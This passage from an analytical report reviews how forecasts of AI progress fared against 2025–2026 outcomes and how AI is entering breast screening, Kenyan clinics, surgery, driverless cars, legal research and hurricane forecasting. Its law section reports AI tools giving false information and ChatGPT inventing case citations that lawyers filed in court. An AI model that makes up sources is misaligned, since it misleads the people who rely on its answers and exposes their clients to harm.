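The largest errors in the table are about mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found while working with the company's model Claude (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. It is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one (Yates 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

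Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. The proof runs to 17 million lines, far too many for a person to read, but volunteers checked it in a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Lean's mathematical library, and several independent programs then checked the reasoning.

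OpenAI had already released a solution to another Millennium Prize Problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September. Todd credits that solution to AI, whereas someone could argue that AI did not solve Alpöge's problem by itself, because he worked with Claude. Even the earlier of the two ESPAI forecasts was therefore 24 years too late. More than 1,000 researchers took part in the fourth round, in December 2024, less than two years before the Navier–Stokes solution.

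It is less clear whether AI has met the ESPAI milestone for proving publishable theorems. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026, but people had posed those problems, and the milestone also requires the machine to come up with the theorems.

LEAP's experts did better, partly because the organisers also counted problems that AI substantially helped to solve. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance by 2030 and a 60 per cent chance by 2040. Under the Brier rule, where lower is better, those forecasts score 0.64 and 0.16, while a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25 on each question. One event is weak evidence against a forecast of 20 per cent, since events with that probability should happen one time in five. But the experts also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) of extremely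 difficult mathematics problems. Their median forecast was a score of 75 per cent by 2030, and models reached 94 per cent by September 2026.

Todd, a panel member who expected faster progress than most of the others, also made forecasts that were far too low. He forecast a FrontierMath score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026, and gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027. He says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also says he misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that has risen from 2 to 4 per cent will next double to 8 per cent, rather than gain another two points as one would naturally guess. Some people did foresee the results in mathematics. Todd mentions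 a July 2025 prediction by Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

### Experts and superforecasters

The best comparison of experts with superforecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Between June and October 2022, 169 people forecast developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four questions about AI:

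| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters were further off on every AI question. The experts' better record may owe as much to optimism as to knowledge, because climate experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about technology in their field, and their forecasts were less accurate. The median climate expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Climate experts expected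 machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But the average individual in either group failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat extending the trend. These results give some support to the surveys' practice of combining answers, and are a reason to compare any expert forecast with a simple trend line.

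LEAP's forecasts underestimated progress in programming, as they had in mathematics. In late 2025 the organisers asked about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming tasks. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader objected that the advance was smaller than the percentages suggest, because the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the leading models before it had each solved one and together had solved three different problems. The objection is fair, but GPT-5.2 still reached 33 per cent about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

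Most forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026 the best models would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take an expert three hours. Models reached that level in the spring. Todd reviewed 18 months of such forecasts and concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The XPT results show the same ranking. But Todd has long argued that AI might advance very quickly, and his review concentrates on questions he had answered himself, so it is less systematic than the XPT.

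### People who expected faster progress

AI progress did not surprise everyone. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people, most of them recruited through social media and a newsletter, forecast the state of AI a year later. Most had some experience of AI work, usually five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030, much earlier than ESPAI respondents did. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results:

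| Measure, end of 2025 | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
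| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts were much closer to the actual results than those from LEAP or the XPT, but the task was easier because the forecasters looked only a year ahead and two thirds of those on the leaderboard answered after OpenAI had announced results for its o3 model. Those results account for the two higher starting scores. The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified.

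The AI Futures Project expected even more. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's creators, calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. At those rates, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 to 18 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo were assessing their own predictions, and the range of 70 to 90 per cent that Todd quotes is not an independent check because it also comes from the AI Futures Project.

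They then made the opposite mistake and underestimated how fast AI would progress. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI agents had improved at programming over the previous few months faster than they had expected. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up AI research by more than they had expected. They based this on an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

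The heads of AI companies were too optimistic, but Todd thinks only slightly. He estimates that what they said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that follows prominent public predictions, had settled five by September 2026. It marked four as wrong, including claims that AI would write 90 per cent of code, and be smarter than any human, by the end of 2025. The two assessments differ mainly because the website counts a prediction that comes true a year late as wrong, while Todd counts it as a near miss. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are also weak evidence about company leaders in general.

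### Physical work and adoption

Researchers clearly expected progress in mathematics and programming to come later than it did. There is less evidence that they expected progress in physical work too soon, and apart from laundry, it consists mostly of revised forecasts. In 2016, researchers expected machines to be able to do a truck driver's job by 2027, but by 2023 they had moved the date to about 2035. Revised forecasts are weaker evidence than outcomes because respondents can overlook what machines already do. The 2023 respondents also gave a future date for winning at poker, which Pluribus had done four years earlier. Still, the revisions fit this pattern, as the date for truck driving moved eight years later while the date for proving publishable theorems moved 14 years earlier.

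Language models' weaknesses fit this pattern. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI's abilities in February 2026 as "jagged". Leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture or reason about physical space.

Forecasts of AI adoption were a little low for 2025. Most LEAP participants expected people to use AI for about 4 per cent of work by the end of that year, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7 per cent. The experts' forecast of 18 per cent of work hours in 2030 looks about right so far. Growth to that level from 4.1 per cent in November 2024 implies about 5.3 per cent by the end of 2025 if use grew at a constant percentage rate, or 6.6 per cent if it rose in a straight line.

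Revenue grew much faster than forecasters expected. The forecast in Epoch AI's review was nearly 50 per cent too low, even though the forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but a correct one would have raised the forecast to at most about $19 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Revenue figures don't show what customers use AI for.

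Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, says there has been none. Public concern about technology was the one social change they clearly overestimated.

### From benchmarks to hospitals and courts

A good record on benchmarks is evidence only about feasibility, and only for work that resembles the benchmarks. Epoch AI describes the RE-Bench problems as "clean", with quick feedback and few things happening at once, and warns that a high score does not mean AI can take over AI research. Hospital work is even messier, because a doctor may have to treat one patient before the test results arrive while three others wait.

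Progress in mathematics is a reason not to dismiss benchmarks altogether. Todd had expected a wide gap between solving problems with known answers and having new insights, but AI crossed it within about a year. However, a computer can check a new proof as reliably as it can mark an old exam. It can't check in the same way whether a treatment was right for a patient or whether a judge gave the correct weight to a witness. Researchers may therefore be too cautious about the parts of medicine and law that a computer can check, such as whether a citation exists, without being too cautious about the rest.

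Benchmark scores also tell us little about whose long-run forecasts to trust. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that forecasters who were about right on benchmarks had a median date of 2030 for human-level AI, which "would naively indicate" that AI is on course for that date. But respondents who expected it after 2030 forecast the benchmarks equally well. People can agree on next year's scores but disagree about how much those scores matter outside the test. In the XPT, too, accuracy on the questions settled so far was almost unrelated to people's views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

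Very few of the forecasts that can now be checked are directly about high-stakes work. The best known is from 2016, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. AI Forecast Ledger marks this forecast as wrong. But it is only one prediction, by an unusually confident researcher, and respondents to that year's ESPAI survey were far more cautious about surgeons.

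In the XPT, both experts and superforecasters expected progress on cheap hydrogen and carbon capture to come much faster than it did. These climate questions may be a better guide than the XPT's AI questions to how quickly hospitals will adopt AI. Cheap hydrogen and carbon capture depend on companies building expensive equipment, obtaining permits and finding customers, and a hospital that wants a surgical robot faces similar obstacles.

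## Where AI has entered medicine, driving, law and storm warning

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly wherever its errors could do serious harm. A complex model can fail in conditions its developers never tested. Organisations that would be held responsible for a failure therefore start with small trials and expand only when those go well, and regulators often require this. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is software that predicts individual behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. The agencies that use these predictions still rely mostly on simple, decades-old regression formulas.

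Medicine, driving, law and storm warning are a good test of this argument because mistakes in all four can ruin or end lives, yet AI has spread through them at very different speeds.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this method or to reading with AI support, and Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the AI group, software gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to look at. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

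| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. They tend to be aggressive, so saving labour would not justify missing more of them. The researchers set out to show that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 per cent. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, with a margin of uncertainty from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the AI method met that standard. Because that range includes no difference, AusDoc's headline claims more than the trial established. The evidence that screening with AI finds a larger share of cancers is firmer, though the improvement did not extend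 to cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

In earlier results from the trial, AI support increased the number of cancers detected by 29 per cent and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. That is a large reduction for an understaffed specialty, though far short of the replacement of radiologists that Hinton predicted in 2016. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers rather than deaths, so it can't show how many lives the method would save.

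Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening, and it is spreading elsewhere in Europe. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says a region can start simply by adding the software to its existing computer systems. At least one radiologist still reads every mammogram, but the software now determines whether a second one does. Before the trial, every woman had the protection of a second reading.

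### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of training rather than a doctor. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check the officer's notes during each visit. A green mark means the model found no problem, and a yellow one offers advice that the officer can ignore. A red alert interrupts the officer, who has to acknowledge it before going on. An earlier version required someone to press a button for advice, and officers used it in only about 60 per cent of visits.

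*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Penda and OpenAI employ the study's main authors, so both organisations had an interest in the result. But in follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

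A randomised trial then tested whether the tool improved patients' outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients in the AI group, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

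Expert reviewers were more likely to judge an officer's diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the tool. Patients did not end up clearly healthier, perhaps partly because so few were going to get worse anyway and partly because officers often disregarded good advice. The reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92 per cent of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice in full in 20 per cent of these cases and ignored it in 23 per cent, and the reviewers considered the officer's response unjustified in 72 per cent.

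Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to do better than GPT-4o, which is now old. But a better model will help patients only if officers, who make the final decision, act on its advice. Price is not the obstacle, as the model cost four US cents per patient and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents. In 2025, Korom and colleagues described large-scale use of medical AI as still limited, and thought the main problem was now fitting models into clinics rather than the quality of the models.

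### Robots that operate

Surgeons use robots in almost a quarter of US operations, but the surgeon controls every movement, according to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025). The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* classes most commercial surgical robots at level 0, meaning they have no autonomy.

The experiment in the programme's title went further. In *SRT-H*, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained AI models to control a da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot, during part of a gallbladder removal. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the method. The researchers recorded about 17 hours of people operating the robot on tissue from 34 pigs. One model learned to choose the next step from the camera images and to detect when the previous step had gone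 wrong. A second model learned to turn each of the first model's instructions into about two seconds of movement.

The robot completed all 17 steps of clipping and cutting on each of eight gallbladders that were new to it, correcting its own mistakes. People helped only by loading new clips and changing the tools. In a rough comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41 per cent longer.

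Eight successes out of eight is a small sample. A robot that failed in 30 per cent of operations would still have about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The organs also came from dead animals, so they did not bleed or move with breathing.

By September 2026 a different team had tested a surgical robot on live animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four rabbits. They used these to train a two-armed robot, which completed the operation on three of four other rabbits. Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy. A surgeon supervised the robot and told it when to start each new phase, because the software meant to recognise the phases had failed with the operating-room camera.

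Their method could ease the shortage of training data that makes surgery unlike Go, since surgeons still perform most keyhole operations by hand and nobody records how their instruments move. But training the system first on rabbit cadavers did not change any decision it made in the live animals, which is discouraging if robots are to learn surgery mostly from substitutes.

Cockerill (2026), in *World First*, reports that humanoid robots removed gallbladders from live pigs in July 2026. Surgeons controlled the robots remotely, so the operations were not autonomous. No machine can yet do close to a surgeon's whole job, which researchers in 2023 expected machines to be able to do only after 2050. Human surgeons remain responsible for every robotic operation on a patient.

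### Cars and trucks without drivers

Driving is the only one of the four fields in which machines regularly do the whole job with nobody supervising from the driver's seat. The best independent evidence on their safety is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body. The study compares about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a driver between 2021 and 2024 with about 222 billion miles that people drove in the same places over the same period.

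Driverless-car companies have had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people report only about half of their crashes to the police. To make the records comparable, the researchers counted only the company-reported crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer crashes that caused injuries. The reduction varied from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human one.

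Waymo's own figures cover more than four times the distance. By March 2026 its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a driver and had about three crashes with serious injuries. The company would expect about 50 from people driving the same distance in the same areas, so its cars had 94 per cent fewer. Waymo has a commercial interest in these numbers, but it publishes the underlying crash reports, its methods have passed peer review, and the independent study points the same way. In Austin, where the early sample was small, Waymo now reports 79 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

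The human figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the comparison doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober professional. Waymo says nobody has public data good enough for a comparison with taxi drivers. Its figures leave out motorways, and none of the cities has much snow. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each person killed, so 220 million miles is too little to settle whether the cars cause fewer deaths. The results also don't apply to driverless cars in general. IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its mileage.

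Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, eleven years after Google began the project. By September 2026 it operated in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It provided a record 1,528,823 rides in California that month, but nearly half the miles its cars now drive there are without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo reported in 2026 that its fleet was covering more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it drives less than 0.01% of the more than 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year.

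When a car has no driver, responsibility for an accident falls on the company, and one accident can end its business. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit within weeks, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year.

Driverless trucks are much less advanced. The American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel in spring 2025. Within weeks, at the request of the truck's manufacturer, it put an observer who did not drive back in the driver's seat. By that October its trucks had covered about 100,000 miles without a human driver, a tiny fraction of Waymo's total. A truck driver's whole job involves much more than driving a chosen motorway route, and researchers in 2023 expected machines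 to be able to do all of it by about 2035.

### Legal research and invented cases

Lawyers have taken up AI with much less testing. In the American Bar Association's surveys, the share who said they used it rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 30 per cent in 2024. No regulator has to approve a chatbot before a lawyer uses it to draft a contract or look up a precedent.

Tests of accuracy gave lawyers reason to be careful. In 2024 a Stanford University team led by Varun Magesh put about 200 legal questions to research tools that search a database of real cases before answering. The LexisNexis tool answered 65 per cent of them accurately and gave false or unsupported information in 17 per cent of its answers. For Westlaw's tool, the figures were 42 and 33 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, erred 43 per cent of the time. Connecting a model to real cases evidently helped,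 but lawyers still needed to check the answers.

AI also saved time. Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and his colleagues had 127 law students do six legal tasks, some with AI and some without. They measured productivity by dividing the quality score for each piece of work by the minutes it took. On the tasks where AI made a clear difference, it raised productivity by between 34 and 140 per cent. OpenAI's o1-preview model introduced some invented material, while Vincent AI, a specialised legal tool, led to about as many errors of this kind as working without AI. Law students may gain more from AI than experienced lawyers would, and they don't risk losing a client when doing exercises. Both studies tested models that are now well out of date, so today's error rates are probably lower and the time savings larger.

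Courts have continued to hold the lawyer responsible. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The fine was widely reported, but others went on to do the same. By the end of 2025 the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected several hundred court decisions worldwide that dealt with invented citations or similar errors, a count that leaves out errors nobody noticed. Checking whether a case exists takes a minute, so these decisions suggest that some lawyers trust AI without doing even that.

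### Hurricane forecasts

In storm warning, AI went from experiment to everyday use within about a year. Google DeepMind and the US National Hurricane Center announced a partnership in June 2025, and the centre's forecasters consulted DeepMind's experimental cyclone model during that year's season. The model learned from decades of weather records and thousands of past cyclones, whereas older models calculate the weather from the laws of physics. It produces many possible tracks for each storm. On average, its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which can give a town another day to prepare.

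In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the leading physics-based models. Meteorologists measured accuracy by the distance between where a model placed a storm and where the storm went. One season has few storms, so the same lead may not hold in later years.

People still write the official forecast and issue the warnings, and local officials decide whether to evacuate. Those decisions depend on how many people live on the coast and how long evacuation traffic takes to clear, as well as on how accurately the storm's track is forecast.

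### Whether high stakes slow adoption

Surgery and driving support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that caution slows the adoption of AI. No hospital lets a robot operate on patients unsupervised, and driverless cars remain a tiny share of traffic after 17 years of work. This doesn't quite prove that caution caused the delay, because the cars weren't good enough for most of that time. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that caution also limited how fast the cars could improve.

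Storm warning fits their argument less well. Few errors do more harm than a missed hurricane, yet the forecasters adopted AI quickly. They could test a new model on past storms, then run it beside the old ones during a real season, without putting anyone at risk. They also learned within days whether its forecasts were right. Researchers could test breast-screening software on old mammograms too, but they then had to wait two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. The difficulty of finding errors before they hurt someone seems to slow adoption in these cases more than the severity of the errors does.

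Law is the clearest exception. Lawyers adopted AI quickly even though its errors were frequent and could lose a client's case. They needed nobody's permission and faced penalties only afterwards, whereas a robot surgeon or a driverless taxi needs approval before it treats patients or carries passengers. The argument therefore applies best where someone can refuse permission in advance, and where the machine acts by itself instead of advising a person who can overrule it.

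Waymo estimates that its cars, which drive 4 million miles a week, prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that is right, each year of slow expansion results in injuries that more of these cars would have prevented. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, accepts that the cars have been safer on a limited scale, but argues that the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

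A more general objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people have adopted AI faster than earlier technologies. Bengio and colleagues report that it has spread faster than the personal computer did, and that at least 700 million people were using leading systems every week by early 2026. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but the share is probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

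Narayanan and Kapoor had already disputed the comparison with the personal computer. A computer was a large expense for a family in the 1980s, whereas anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. Counting users also ignores how much they use it. Their reply is especially persuasive for high-stakes work, because someone who asks a chatbot about a rash counts as a weekly user even though no hospital has had to change anything. The objection to their view is stronger for lawyers and doctors who already use chatbots in their private lives, because they can start using them at work without waiting for their employers to decide.

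## Economic models of what AI could do to jobs and growth

Economists estimating AI's effect on a whole economy usually start with exposure, the share of tasks that AI is judged able to do or speed up. They then make assumptions about how many firms will use AI and how much those firms will save. Their estimates range from almost no extra growth to unprecedented growth.

### How researchers measure exposure

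For *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They called an occupation automatable only if "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could do every task in it, given enough data. They labelled only the occupations they felt most sure about.

To extend the labels to 702 occupations, they used O\*NET, a US government database that rates occupations on standard scales. They chose nine scales for things they thought were hard for machines, including finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. They fitted a statistical model of how the 70 labels varied with these scales, then used it to estimate the probability that each occupation was automatable. Occupations with a probability above 70 per cent accounted for 47 per cent of US employment.

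Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. It scored about 0.89, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the labels follow a consistent pattern, but they could still be wrong. O\*NET's example of a high level of manual dexterity is open-heart surgery, so a model built on the assumption that dexterity is hard for machines was bound to rate surgeons as difficult to automate. Frey and Osborne expected transport and logistics to be in the first wave of automation, and creative work to be safe for decades. AI has since advanced faster in writing and mathematics than in driving trucks.

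Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated individual tasks and work activities instead of whole occupations. They counted a task as exposed if a language model would at least halve the time a person needs to do it, with no loss of quality. Some tasks met this test with a chatbot alone, and others only with extra software built around the model. The ratings came from the researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, from contractors who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models, and from GPT-4.

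About 15 per cent of tasks were exposed to a chatbot alone. With extra software, the share rose to 47 per cent according to the human judges and 56 per cent according to GPT-4. When each task that needed extra software was counted as half a task, 19 per cent of workers were in occupations where more than half the tasks were exposed. Exposure was higher in occupations that depend on writing and programming and lower in those that depend on science and critical thinking. These ratings date from early 2023, so the share exposed to a chatbot alone must be higher now.

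The human judges and GPT-4 agreed on 81 per cent of the ratings for a chatbot alone, but two judges who each picked 15 per cent of tasks at random would agree about three quarters of the time. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.22, though it rose to 0.65 when tasks that needed extra software counted in full. Averages for whole occupations are therefore more trustworthy than ratings of single tasks. Eloundou and colleagues say that their judges knew AI better than they knew the jobs. The human judges and GPT-4 had particular trouble with tasks for which a rule or custom requires human oversight or empathy, such as making decisions and counselling, and these tasks are common in medicine and law.

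AI specialists made the judgements underlying both studies, so neither independently confirms what AI researchers expect. Frey and Osborne's labels came from members of the profession that ESPAI surveys, and most of Eloundou's team worked for a company that sells AI. Economists who base a growth forecast on either study adopt those judgements and add their own assumptions about cost, use and how industries depend on one another.

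### Why exposure is not job loss

Frey and Osborne estimated that machines might be able to do 47 per cent of the US jobs that existed in 2010 after "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They didn't forecast employment or count new jobs that the same machines might create. Newspapers widely reported the figure as a prediction of lost jobs, and American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* still describes it as the share of US jobs that "could be lost".

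Suppose the staff of a law firm spend half their time on exposed tasks, and AI halves the time those tasks take. Work that used to need 100 hours now needs 75. The firm could dismiss a quarter of its staff, or it could cut its fees, take on a third more work and keep everyone. The staff are equally exposed either way. Their jobs depend on how many more people would hire a lawyer at the lower price, which exposure studies don't measure. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish between tasks in which AI would help a worker and tasks in which it would replace one.

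### Acemoglu's calculation

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) used exposure to estimate AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital. He relied on Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, a small saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity by the size of the saving multiplied by that part's share of the economy. For example, if firms save 10 per cent on tasks that make up 5 per cent of GDP, productivity rises by about 0.5 per cent.

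Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, write the calculation as a product of four numbers:

TFP gain over ten years = exposed share of GDP × share of exposed tasks worth giving to AI × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

Acemoglu takes the first number, 19.9 per cent, from Eloundou's ratings. The second, 23 per cent, comes from Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated how often a US firm would find computer vision worth its price. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 per cent of GDP. The third number, 27 per cent, is the average labour saving in two studies, one of customer-service staff and one of professional writing. Since labour accounts for 57 per cent of the cost of these tasks, a 27 per cent saving on labour reduces their total cost by 15.4 per cent.

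The gain is therefore 4.6 per cent of 15.4 per cent, or 0.7 per cent over ten years, about 0.07 percentage points a year. The ten-year gain would roughly equal four months of normal US economic growth. Some summaries, including the blog post *AI Economics* (2026), give an annual figure of 0.06, which corresponds to a labour share of 53.5 per cent.

The 23 per cent figure is the weakest input. As Aghion and Bunel point out, it concerns computer vision, not language models, and rests on the assumption that AI will be no cheaper in ten years than it was at the time of the study. The 27 per cent figure could be too low, because better models should save more time. It could also be too high, because the two studies measured work in which mistakes do little harm, and a hospital would have to spend some of the time it saved on checking the AI's output.

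*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu's paper sets out to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but leaves out the most important ones. This criticism of the paper's scope is fair, because the four numbers describe existing tasks done more cheaply, so the result would not include a new drug or material.

### The same formula with other inputs

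Aghion and Bunel keep Acemoglu's formula and change three of the four inputs. The table changes them one at a time.

| Change | Exposed | Worth giving to AI | Labour saving | Labour share | TFP gain, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.07 |
| Broader exposure | 60% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.21 |
| Cheaper computing | 60% | 50% | 27% | 57% | 0.46 |
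| Larger savings | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 0.68 |

Raising exposure to 60 per cent triples the estimate. That figure comes from a study of the abilities each occupation requires, which is a looser test than whether AI would halve the time a task takes. It is also a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is close to the share of GDP. Their change to the share of exposed tasks worth giving to AI is easier to defend. They assume that computing costs will keep falling by 22 per cent a year, which would make about half of the exposed tasks worth giving to AI within ten years. They raise the labour saving by including a study of programmers that Acemoglu had left out because it tested too narrow a task. Their estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, using the lowest and highest plausible values of every input.

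They also use a different method, which takes an earlier technology's effect on growth as the estimate for AI. Electricity added about 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in Europe in the 1920s, and computers and the internet added about 0.8 in the United States from the mid-1990s. These figures are useful comparisons, but using them as forecasts assumes that AI is as important as electricity or computers.

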